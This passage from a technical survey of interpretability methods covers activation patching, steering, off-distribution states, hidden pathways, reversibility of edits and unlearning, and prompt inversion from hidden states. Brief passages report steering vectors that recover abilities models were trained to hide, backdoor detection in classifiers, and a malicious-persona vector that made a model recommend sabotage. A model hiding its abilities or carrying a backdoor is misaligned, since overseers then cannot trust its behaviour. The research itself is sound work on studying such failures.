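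The size of an effect does not identify the variable that a direction carries. In the example with two numbers, patching along the change and patching along the gradient both give a ratio of exactly 1, but only the first follows what the input does to the state. The false pathway in the three-number network also matches the whole-state effect exactly, so it would pass the check. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 has an effect about 14 per cent larger than that of the whole state, although it passed their other tests. A researcher could even train a direction to match the whole-state effect, and a ratio near 1 would then be no evidence for it. To identify the variable, researchers need to test rival hypotheses that predict different outputs. Geiger and colleagues did this and found that coordinates that seemed to store a judgement about two words stored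 the words themselves.

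## Whether pushing a state outside its natural range spoils the test

In the first section's network for finding the larger of two numbers, ablation gave a misleading result and patching did not, although no input could have produced either altered state. Such states are hard to avoid because most interventions change only part of a state. Divergence is the distance between the states an intervention produces and natural states, which are those the network produces on real inputs.

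### How a swap leaves the natural range

Grant and colleagues use a circle to show how easily copying part of one state into another can produce a state outside the natural range. Suppose a state contains two numbers, and natural states fill a disc of radius r around zero. The source state is (r, 0) and the base state is (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Copying the first number from the source into the base gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc even though each number occurs in natural states. Its distance from the centre is r√2, about 41 per cent more than the radius.

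They prove that swapping numbers between enough pairs of states will produce a state outside almost any natural range. The exceptions are ranges in which every value of one number can occur with every value of the others, such as a box whose sides line up with the axes.

To see whether this happens in practice, they tested three methods on language models from the Llama family: adding a mean difference, DAS, and replacing states with the output of a sparse autoencoder (a tool that rebuilds a state from a small number of learned features). They used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the altered states would have to move for their distribution to match the natural one. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states, even where the intervention reliably produced the intended behaviour.

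In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare states rebuilt by sparse autoencoders with real ones using another measure, the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of states. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, rebuilt states were 1.99 from real ones, while two sets of real states were 0.22 apart. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the distances were 6.91 and 2.60. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that steered states almost surely match none produced by a prompt, as the next section discusses.

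### Ignored differences and hidden pathways

Divergence does not undermine most claims if it has no effect on what later layers compute. If a later layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and v is a change for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and everything computed from that product stays the same. Likewise, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 1 to 3 makes no difference, even if 3 never occurs alongside the rest of the state.

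Divergence is harmful ("pernicious") when it activates a hidden pathway. This is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. The dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described are one example. Grant and colleagues give another, in which the intervention is an ordinary mean difference.

Their network has a state (a, b, c, d) and three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

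- Unit 1 is 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5.
- Unit 2 is b − 0.5.
- Unit 3 is a + b − c − d.

The score is the sum of the three units. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two natural states, and the average state for A minus the average state for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
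| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the difference moves both B states into class A, so judged by output alone, the intervention succeeds in both cases. But B₁ changes class only because unit 3 becomes active, and no natural state of either class activates unit 3. B₂ changes class through unit 1, which is also what puts A₁ in class A. The two altered states are equally far from their nearest natural states (about 0.87), so a researcher could not use distance alone to decide which result to trust.

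Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state to the nearest point between the natural A states. This cancels the change of class, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused it. The check is less decisive than it looks, because it also cancels the change for B₂, which never needed the hidden pathway. The nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of A₁ and A₂, and the network gives that average a score of zero in both cases.

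### Changes that wait for a context

A hidden pathway can also leave the output as expected in one context and alter it in another. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number k that stands for the context. The class with the highest of these scores wins, and ties go to A:

- A scores unit 1 + unit 2 + half of unit 3.
- B always scores 0.25.
- C scores unit 3 + k − 1.

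For the altered B₁, A scores 0.25 and C scores k − 0.5. The network therefore answers A, as the researcher intended, when k is below 0.75, and C when k is above 0.75. With any of the four natural states, the network cannot answer C until k exceeds 1.25. When k is between 0.75 and 1.25, the intervention causes an unintended answer, which an experiment run only at k = 0 would not reveal. Grant and colleagues recommend repeating interventions in varied contexts, but accept that nobody can test them all.

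### Whether distance finds the harmful cases

Researchers usually check for divergence by comparing altered states with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for Gemma 3. States altered by patching, steering or added noise had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Cosine similarity is not a sensitive measure here, because natural states from different inputs typically had similarities of 0.997 or more with one another. A more useful comparison is with the same interventions at the next token, which moved the states about as far but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a hidden pathway that starts at only one of the two positions still could.

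Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from the natural range identifies harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models answered as before. After each intervention, they could switch the pathways off and see whether the answer changed back. If it did, the intervention had produced the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

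They then asked whether any measure could identify these cases without access to the switch. For their own measure, they recorded the range of values that each MLP neuron in later layers takes in natural runs that give the same answer. They then repeated the intervention with every neuron held inside its range and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. In the three-unit network, unit 3 is always zero for natural A states, so holding it at zero would return B₁ to class B. B₂ would stay in class A because its units have the same values as A₁'s.

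The table gives the AUROC for successful interventions in Pythia-6.9B on a task of choosing "he" or "she". Guessing scores 0.5. For the last column, Liu and Chen first moved the later activity towards that of similar natural runs.

| What the planted pathway does | Distance from nearest natural state | Neurons held in range | Moved towards natural runs, then held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses new units | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
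| Drives one existing neuron | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Drives 64 neurons | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Drives 128 neurons, each within its natural range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Distance from the nearest natural state did worse than guessing at separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural states. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small push change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger push. Across all models and tasks, distance never scored above 0.62.

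The first three rows favor the new measure, because those pathways produce exactly the abnormal neurons it is designed to detect. The last row is a harder test. Grant and colleagues give a small example of the same problem, in which the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄ and natural inputs always make h₁ equal to h₂. Copying only h₂ from the source (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1). The output falls from 1 to −1, matching the source's output, although h₁ normally cancels h₂. Each value is within its natural range, but natural inputs never produce this combination. In Qwen2.5-7B, none of the measures reliably detected pathways of this kind on the pronoun task.

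Liu and Chen also found that DAS tends to select hidden pathways. When they trained it on models with any of the first three kinds of pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mostly on those pathways. The share was only 0.2 to 7 per cent in GPT-2 on a task about singular and plural verbs, for which the natural signal was strong.

Planted pathways cannot show how common natural ones are, so Liu and Chen ran the same measure on the unmodified models. For whole-state patches, mean differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. But when they barred DAS from the main directions in the state, about 30 per cent of its successes on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspect. The low rates suggest that the first three methods rarely succeed by driving single neurons to abnormal values, since the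 measure had caught 80 to 94 per cent of planted cases of that sort. However, it had caught at most 2.6 per cent of the cases in which every neuron stayed in range, so the low rates are almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of normal values.

### Training patches to stay close

Instead of detecting harmful divergence afterwards, a researcher can train the intervention to avoid it. Grant and colleagues do this for DAS with the counterfactual latent loss. For each patched state ĥ, they find natural states that already have the values the patch is meant to produce, and average them to get a target, t. The loss is

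½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t)

so it falls as the patched state gets closer to the target and points in a more similar direction. In the Alpaca model, adding a small amount of this loss to the usual objective reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

In a synthetic task with ten classes, they also tried the loss on its own, applying it only to the directions that carry the variables. Divergence fell from 0.032 with the usual objective to 0.007 with the new one, and IIA went from 0.997 to 0.9988.

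Lower divergence also went with better transfer. Grant and colleagues learned the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another group with different spacing. Over 30 training runs, divergence during training explained 73 per cent of the variation in IIA on the new group, and each 0.01 increase in divergence went with a drop in IIA of about 0.3 percentage points. The runs used three objectives, so some of the relationship may reflect other differences between them.

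The target is defined by an average, which may not itself be a natural state. In the synthetic task, each class forms a single cluster, so its average looks like a typical member, but in the three-unit network, the average of the A states isn't in class A. Grant and colleagues also warn that reducing divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

Liu and Chen penalised unnatural activity in later layers instead of at the patched site. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that depended mostly on the three more visible kinds of pathway from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent. The success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The penalty helped much less when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal, and 92 to 100 per cent of the remaining successes still used the planted pathways.

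### Steering along a curve

Averages and straight lines cause problems when natural states lie on a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the model's states for each answer and found that the seven averages form a loop in the order of the week. They then moved the state from one day to another in small steps, either in a straight line or along a smooth curve fitted through the averages.

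Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, which cuts across the inside of the loop, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle of the path an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from the model's natural spread of answers. For days, the curve scored 0.34 and the line 0.93. For people's ages, the curve scored 5.21 and the line 13.49. Over four tasks, the curve's outputs were on average 2.8 times closer to natural ones than the line's.

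They also searched for states that would make the outputs change naturally. The paths they found resembled the fitted curve more than the straight line (R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for days). This is better evidence that the curve matters to later layers, because the search targeted the outputs rather than the curve.

These tasks are unusually convenient because the answer is the concept itself and the researchers know its order in advance. Refusal and flattery have no such obvious order, so *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the curved surface from unlabeled states. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that the best steering directions for separate clusters of states differ substantially from the single direction fitted to all states, which also suggests that one straight push cannot suit every state.

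Luo and colleagues correct the state after steering it. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise, on a billion natural states. They add noise to the steered state and use the diffusion model to remove it, which brings the state back towards the natural range. When they steered for sentiment, personas and sparse-autoencoder features, this correction made the text more fluent for the same strength of effect. But the diffusion model processes one state at a time, so it can produce a natural-looking state that doesn't suit the surrounding prompt. Natural outputs also don't establish that the mechanism is natural, as the planted pathways show.

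### How the dose changes the question

In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) pushed states out of their natural range on purpose. They added random noise to the activations in every layer of image classifiers, ran each image up to 1,000 times, and counted how often the classifier predicted each class.

With a little noise, the results depended on the image. At a noise level of 0.2, a typical picture of a horse was still mostly classified as "horse", while an unusual one had begun to shift towards "bird" or "airplane". Ren and colleagues define an image's escape noise as the lowest level at which no more than half of the runs give its original class. Images with low escape noise tended to be the ones that other researchers had identified as memorised by training many models with and without them, which takes much more computation. Escape noise also fell as Ren and colleagues gave more of the training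 images random labels.

With a lot of noise, the image stopped mattering. Ren and colleagues prove this for networks whose units output zero when their input is negative. If σ is the noise level, the scores for the classes can be written as

scores = σn + e

where n depends on the network's weights and the random draw but not on the image, and e depends on the image but stays within a fixed limit. Dividing every score by σ does not change which is highest, and it leaves n + e/σ, in which the image's contribution shrinks towards zero.

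For example, suppose one image scores 4 for the first class and 1 for the second, another scores 1 and 4, and the noise subtracts σ from the first score and adds σ to the second. At σ = 1, the scores become 3 and 2 for the first image and 0 and 5 for the second, so the images are still assigned different classes. At σ = 2, they become 2 and 3 for the first image and −1 and 6 for the second, so both images are assigned the second class.

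We can still learn about the network from the results at high noise. Some classifiers had a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes them assign a chosen class to images containing a trigger pattern. Nearly all runs on these classifiers ended in that class, even though no image contained the trigger. Ordinary classifiers spread their answers over many classes. This difference appeared with five kinds of backdoor but was weaker in a vision transformer.

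A weak intervention therefore measures how securely a network classifies one image, while a strong version of the same intervention measures a bias in the network's weights. This also suggests a check for strong steering or scaling, such as multiplying part of a state by 100. If very different prompts give the same output after the intervention, the result no longer describes how the model handled any of them.

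### When the claim needs an unnatural state

Some questions can only be answered with states that ordinary runs never produce. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) consider a component B that copies its input from a component A, where both are 0 in the original run. One hypothesis is that the output is a + b, and another is that it is a + b + a(b − a).

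| Intervention | a | b | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 1 and hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Patching one component at a time cannot distinguish the hypotheses. Patching both A and B can, but it creates a combination that never occurs naturally, because B always copies A. Kadu and colleagues compared the two designs in 185 runs on three language models. In 171 runs, the mean square of the kind of difference that distinguishes such hypotheses was more than ten times larger when they patched both sites than when they patched one at a time.

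Kadu and colleagues then used joint patches on the GPT-2 Small heads that complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, to test whether a later head that picks the name has the same effect after an earlier head changes. When they held the later head's output fixed, changing the earlier head altered that effect by a median of 2.62 per cent of its typical size, and a replication on 24 new prompts gave similarly small changes. They call the result exploratory, but it supports reusing measurements of single heads in this circuit, and natural states alone could not have provided that support.

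Grant and colleagues stress that whether pushing a state outside its natural range does harm depends on the claim being tested. A researcher who wants to confirm that later layers ignore a direction has to push states along it, even if natural states never vary that way. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, builds this dependence into the claim by defining a result as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions. Under this definition, if a researcher claims only that an explanation holds for swaps between matched prompts, its failure for arbitrary combinations does not contradict the claim.

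A hidden pathway can also be evidence of what a model can do, as Wu and colleagues argued in defence of DAS. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) built steering vectors from correct answers alone and used them to restore most of an ability that models had been prompted or trained to hide. These vectors were nearly at right angles to the ones recorded when the models used the ability openly. The later layers could evidently still produce the right answers, whichever route they normally take.

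## Whether a change can be undone or traced to a real input

Recovering an ability that a model had learned to hide is one way of reversing a change. Researchers might call several quite different checks a "reversibility test", and the term has no settled meaning. Someone who uses it may be asking any of these questions:

- Does putting back what an intervention removed bring back the output?
- Can anyone still recover the information that an intervention erased?
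- Could any real input have produced the altered state?

Whether a change can be undone can depend on what the researcher saved. A researcher who sets an internal state to zero but keeps a copy can put the copy back and restore the output. Without the copy, the researcher could not work out the original state from the zeros.

### Putting back what an intervention removed

Suppose a researcher saves every state at layer 10, sets them all to zero, and puts the saved copies back before layer 11 runs. The output must be the same as it would have been without the edit, because the later layers receive exactly the same numbers. *Transfiver* (2026), which describes a model whose state users can edit, gives the general rule that if undoing an edit restores the full state exactly, the probabilities of the model's later behaviour on the same input are the same as before. This is true of any network,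 so a test that recovers the original output shows only that the code works.

Restoring only part of the state is more informative. In the two-number network whose output is 3a, the state (a, b) = (2, 1) gives 6. If we set both numbers to zero, the output is 0. Restoring only b leaves it at 0, while restoring only a returns it to 6, so the output depends on a.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran a test of this kind on a language model they had trained to track a position through a series of moves. After each move, the model wrote down the current position, including one bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the model's internal state but left the written token unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the flipped value 80 per cent of the time in one version of the task and 91 per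 cent in another.

In one version, blocking attention between two positions in layer 22 removed 94 per cent of the edit's effect, and restoring that one contribution brought the effect back. In the other version, no single component accounted for more than 24 per cent of the effect, and blocking four connections together removed 68.7 per cent. Restoring only one of these connections might bring back little of the effect, as in the circuit where C needs both A and B.

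Another of their experiments shows that a correct state can fail to restore a behaviour, so a failed restoration is weak evidence that the state is unimportant. They gave two models ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated it. They then took the state at the last position from a run with the correct answers and copied it into one layer. In Qwen, this produced 1.4 per cent of the gain from copying the state at that layer and every later one; in Llama, it produced −1.5 per cent. Copying at every later layer gives a large gain to compare against, because it includes the last layer, from which the model computes its next token. Even so, the one-layer copy did almost nothing, probably because later layers still used the shuffled examples at the other positions.

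Shih and colleagues also tried to cancel steering partway through a run by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. If the layers in between had already turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

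Subtracting the vector later doesn't exactly undo the edit, because the layers in between have already responded to it. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers in Llama 3 tend to cancel part of what the previous layer added. If some of the vector has already been cancelled, subtracting all of it pushes the state in the opposite direction. Subtracting the same vector from an unsteered run would show how much this matters.

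### Edits that stay in the cache

Undoing an edit is harder while a model is writing text. To save time, the model caches the keys and values (the vectors that attention reads) of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them for each new token. If a researcher steers the model for ten tokens and then stops, the cache still contains keys and values computed from the altered states. The model also continues from the ten tokens themselves, which may differ from those it would have written without steering.

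A brief intervention can affect later output through the model's stored internal states or through the words it has already generated. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the cached keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt, which is enough to steer the text that follows. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that brief steering at the start of a response can affect the format of the final answer long after the steering has stopped, but does not establish whether the altered states or the generated words cause this.

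Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether steering a model affects its choices after the steering is switched off. They had models write about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. While a model read and wrote about one of the zones, they steered it along the difference between its average internal states for pleasant and unpleasant passages. They then switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. The more they had steered towards pleasant states, the more the model favoured the steered zone.

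To measure the effect of the words alone, Berg and Kaiser ran the finished conversation through the model again without steering, which rebuilt the cache. The words still influenced the choice, but the original cache added to the effect. In a second experiment, they let the models write everything without steering and steered them only while the models reprocessed the finished text. The text was identical in every condition, but the choice still followed the direction and strength of the steering in five of the seven models. Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects.

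The cache sometimes matters less. *VERS* (2026) steered reasoning models only at paragraph breaks, which make up 3 to 5 per cent of the tokens, and processed each answer with and without the steering. The steering changed the probability of the token right after a break by a median factor of 793. The probabilities of other tokens, which the steering could affect only through the cache, changed very little. The amount of steering may explain the difference, since Berg and Kaiser steered whole passages and found larger effects when they steered more of them.

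To undo an edit fully, a researcher has to delete the text the model wrote while the edit was active and rebuild the cache from the remaining text, because switching off the steering code leaves both that text and the cache in place.

### Recovering what an intervention erased

An edit can make a probe fail without removing the information the probe was reading. Suppose a state contains two numbers. The first is 1 if a sentence is a question and 0 if it isn't, and the second matches the first for 80 per cent of sentences. Half of the sentences are questions. A probe fitted before any edit outputs "question" whenever the first number is above 0.5. The table compares this old probe with a new one fitted after each edit.

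| Edit | Old probe's accuracy (%) | New probe's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Multiply the first number by 0.1 | 50 | 100 |
| Set the first number to zero | 50 | 80 |
| Set both numbers to zero | 50 | 50 |

After scaling, the first number is 0.1 for questions, so the old probe never classifies an input as a question, but the new probe can still detect questions by lowering its threshold to 0.05. Setting the first number to zero destroys the information it held, but the new probe can still use the second number. Even when both are zero, attention in a later layer may copy the information back from another token position.

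Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, report the same contrast in three language models. They studied a filter that researchers use to weaken traits such as flattery or humour:

h′ = m + A(h − m), where A = β(I − C)

Here m is the average state when the model shows the trait, C is a matrix fitted to how those states vary, and β is an overall scale. Along each of its main directions, the filter multiplies the state's distance from m by β(1 − c), where c is at least 0 and less than 1. This factor is never zero, so we can always reverse the filter. A linear probe with weights w works just as well on the filtered states if we change its weights to A⁻¹w and adjust its constant.

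With the initial settings, β was 2 and the largest c was 0.17, so the filter enlarged every direction by a factor of at least 1.66 instead of shrinking any.

They then trained new probes on the edited states and compared the filter with LEACE and INLP, two methods designed for erasure. The scores are averages over the three models and seven traits, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Edit | New probe's accuracy (%) |
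|---|---|
| None | 89.3 |
| Reversible filter | 89.3 |
| LEACE, one direction | 66.3 |
| One random direction removed | 89.3 |
| INLP, 20 directions | 66.9 |
| 20 random directions removed | 89.1 |

LEACE and INLP removed much, but not all, of the information a linear probe could read. Some may have survived because each method was fitted on only 120 states and the probes were tested on new ones.

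The model's later layers can't adapt to an edit the way a new probe can, so a number reduced to a tenth of its usual size may hardly affect the output. Razdan and Balamurugan did not generate text after the erasures, so their results don't show what the models could still do.

### Whether unlearning can be reversed

Unlearning changes a model's weights so that it behaves as though it had never trained on certain data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how further training on separate, harmless data can restore the forgotten content. This suggests that some of it was still there, but *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that retraining produces a new model instead of testing the old one. In its own test, which changes only the prompt, emphasising key words in the question recovered about twice as much supposedly forgotten knowledge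 as sampling answers at random, so the unlearned weights must still have held that knowledge.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also left the weights unchanged, but added a vector to the model's states. This recovered some of the forgotten answers, while random noise recovered far fewer. The vector is the same for every question, so it can hardly contain all the answers. The result therefore supports the paper's suggestion that unlearning suppresses knowledge more than removes it.

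When behaviour returns after retraining, it's tempting to conclude that the retraining undid the original change to the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested this directly. If E is the change that an edit made to the weights and U is the change made by later training, the share of the edit that the training reversed is

reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

This measure is 1 if the training exactly undoes the edit and 0 if the two changes are unrelated. Over 20 runs it averaged 0.09 per cent and never exceeded 0.79 per cent. The behaviour still recovered, but the model produced it in a different way. The measure covers only the matrices that contained the edit. In the networks studied in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), however, training on unrelated data did move the weights back along the direction of the erasure. We therefore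 cannot tell from recovered behaviour alone whether training has reversed the edit or produced the behaviour in a different way.

Some methods aim to reverse particular edits. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) changed 100 facts in a model, then reversed either one or 50 of them. In most settings, the results were close to those of a reference model. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reversed many edits by removing a single set of weights, and found that the edits had suppressed the original facts without deleting them.

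Recovery is harder to interpret if the researcher supplies the missing content. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) restored forgotten concepts in image generators by showing the generators a few images of those concepts. This worked well after shallow forgetting but less well when the concept had been more deeply replaced. Some of the recovery could be new learning. A model that had never seen the concept, trained on the same images, would be a fair comparison.

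Failing to recover a behaviour after an edit doesn't prove that the edit removed it, either. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves that no finite set of behavioural tests can certify a removal in general, because a network can keep the old behaviour on a narrow range of inputs between the tested ones.

### Why a state identifies its input

The remaining question is whether a given state has a preimage, meaning a real input that could have produced it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, in transformers that predict the next token, the map from prompts to the state at the last token is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts always give different states. A last-token state from an ordinary run therefore almost surely has only one preimage.

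The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and measures how far apart their states r are when the model's weights are θ:

d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide if d(θ) is zero. Every step in the transformer is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights, so d is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line has no area. For instance, (θ₁ − θ₂)² is zero only on the line where the two weights are equal. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that separates the prompts. Because the model has finitely many possible prompts, the set of weights that make any two of them collide also has no volume.

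Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume. The paper also proves that a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but almost surely can't reduce its volume to zero, so training doesn't create collisions.

Someone could deliberately build a model with collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector. But a search of 100,000 prompts, with about five billion comparisons per model, found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.62 apart. The proof covers models such as GPT-2 and Llama, so it justifies the assumption behind Pimentel and colleagues' argument for those models, but not for BERT itself.

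### Turning states back into text

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its states at one layer. It relies on the fact that a state depends only on its own token and the ones before it:

1. Try tokens in the first position until one produces the first state.
2. Keep that token, and try tokens in the second position until one produces the second state.
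3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

A 20-token prompt for GPT-2 therefore needs at most about a million trials, whereas checking every possible prompt would be infeasible. SipIt also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 such prompts, it recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. It still works when the states contain errors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the closest two candidates.

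An inversion method can return fluent text even when it has failed, so its output needs a check. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, adjust a vector freely until it reproduces the state and only then choose a nearby token. This recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly, or 97.5 per cent with a longer and wider search. In a comparison on 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all of them. Their method does make mistakes visible, however, because they run each chosen token through the model and measure how far the result is from the target state. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger if any token was wrong.

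### Steered states that no prompt produces

Injectivity means that each state has at most one preimage, so some states may have none. A model has finitely many prompts, so its natural states are separate points in a continuous space. Suppose the only natural states on a line were 0, 1 and 3. Moving them all by 0.4 gives 0.4, 1.4 and 3.4, none of which is natural. A shift can turn one natural state into another only if it exactly equals the gap between them, and a random shift almost never will.

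*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that steering a language model almost surely moves its internal state to one that no prompt produces. Steering vectors are not usually random, but a mean difference is a smooth function of the model's weights, so the argument about sets with no volume still applies. A researcher could choose a vector that moves one state exactly onto another prompt's state, but the paper proves that the two runs would then almost surely separate at the next token if the steering continued.

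In whole-state patching, the copied state has a preimage, the source prompt. But the earlier positions still hold states from the base prompt. If the two prompts differ at any of those positions, injectivity implies that no single prompt could produce the combination of states.

The paper also tested steering with a persona vector, which makes a model answer in the style of a malicious character, using ten prompts and three models with up to about a billion parameters. SipIt recovered the prompts from the natural states, but with the steered states it failed at the first token every time. When the researchers forced it to choose the closest token at each position, it usually recovered the original prompt, which the model then answered normally. For example, when asked how to get ahead in a career, the steered Llama model recommended sabotage. SipIt reconstructed the same question from the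 steered states, and the model answered that prompt with advice to set clear goals.

This search considered only prompts of the original length, so the claim that no prompt of any length would match rests on the theorem. However, the theorem is about internal states, and different states can lead to the same text, so it does not establish the paper's claim that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. A prompt that asks the model to play a malicious character might well produce similar answers from a different state.

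### How close is close enough

An exact match is also a very demanding standard. If a millionth were added to one number in a state, almost surely no input would produce the resulting state exactly, but the change would be too small to worry about in an experiment. Even changing the number format can break an exact match. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran the same prompts through TinyLlama in two 16-bit formats. By the last layer, the two versions of a state were 0.93 apart on average, about 1 per cent of the state's length, but the model chose the same first token in all 100 cases.

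A computer can store only finitely many values for each weight, and a finite set of points has no volume, so a proof that ignores sets with no volume doesn't strictly apply to the stored model. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) therefore looked for collisions in practice and found none at normal precision or when the states were rounded to 8 bits. Rounding the states to 4 bits made some of them identical, mostly in deeper layers. For the pairs that were hardest to tell apart, the distance per differing token also tended to shrink as prompts got longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the weights to 4 bits, but the states can still take many values when only the weights are rounded.

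Instead of asking which input gives exactly the same state, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, ask which inputs give nearly the same one. For a state z, they define the set

B = {inputs x for which the distance between f(x) and z is at most ε}

where f(x) is the state that input x produces and ε is a threshold. Whatever the inputs in this set have in common is what the state tells us at that resolution.

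Suppose a state contains a count and, on a much smaller scale, a letter, stored as 0.01 for a, 0.02 for b and so on. For a count of 3 and the letter g, the state is (3, 0.07).

| Threshold ε | Inputs in the set | What the state tells us |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Count 3, letter g | Both |
| 0.2 | Count 3, any letter | The count |
| 1.5 | Counts 2 to 4, any letter | Roughly the count |

Searching all inputs would take too long, so Huang and colleagues trained a second model to suggest inputs that might produce a given state. They ran each suggestion through the original model to check that the resulting state was close enough to the given one. The suggestions could still miss some kinds of input, which would make the state seem more specific than it is. The researchers checked for this in one task by listing the inputs.

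One test of the method used a small transformer that counts how often a letter appears in a string. After attention in the first layer, the inputs with similar states shared the letter g, but some contained it three times and others four. After the MLP, only inputs with three g's remained in the group. In the next layer, at the position where the model gives its answer, the inputs with similar states still had a count of three, but the letters varied. The state there preserved the count but had mostly lost the letter, which was no longer needed for the answer. Patching confirmed that the count reaches the answer by this route.

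Huang and colleagues chose the threshold so that the inputs in the set share a clear concept. A different threshold can give a different answer, so it would be sensible to report results for several. Small differences can also be useful. In the faint-letter example, a threshold of 0.2 hides the letter completely, but a new probe with a large weight, or a later layer with the right weights, could still read it perfectly.

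The two number formats in TinyLlama gave different states but the same token. Persona steering shows the opposite problem with using distance alone, because the natural state nearest the steered one produces quite different text. At a small threshold, no prompt comes close enough to the steered state. At a larger threshold, the first match among the prompts SipIt considered is usually the original prompt, which the model answers without the persona. To find a prompt that has the same effect as a steered state, a researcher would need to compare what the later layers do with each state as well as the distance between the states.

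## Whether tools that describe activations in words read them

A verbaliser is a language model that receives another model's states and describes them in words, often in answer to a question such as "What is the assistant's goal?" Huang and colleagues could check each input their second model suggested by running it through the original model. A verbaliser's answer usually can't be checked this directly, so we need to know where it came from.

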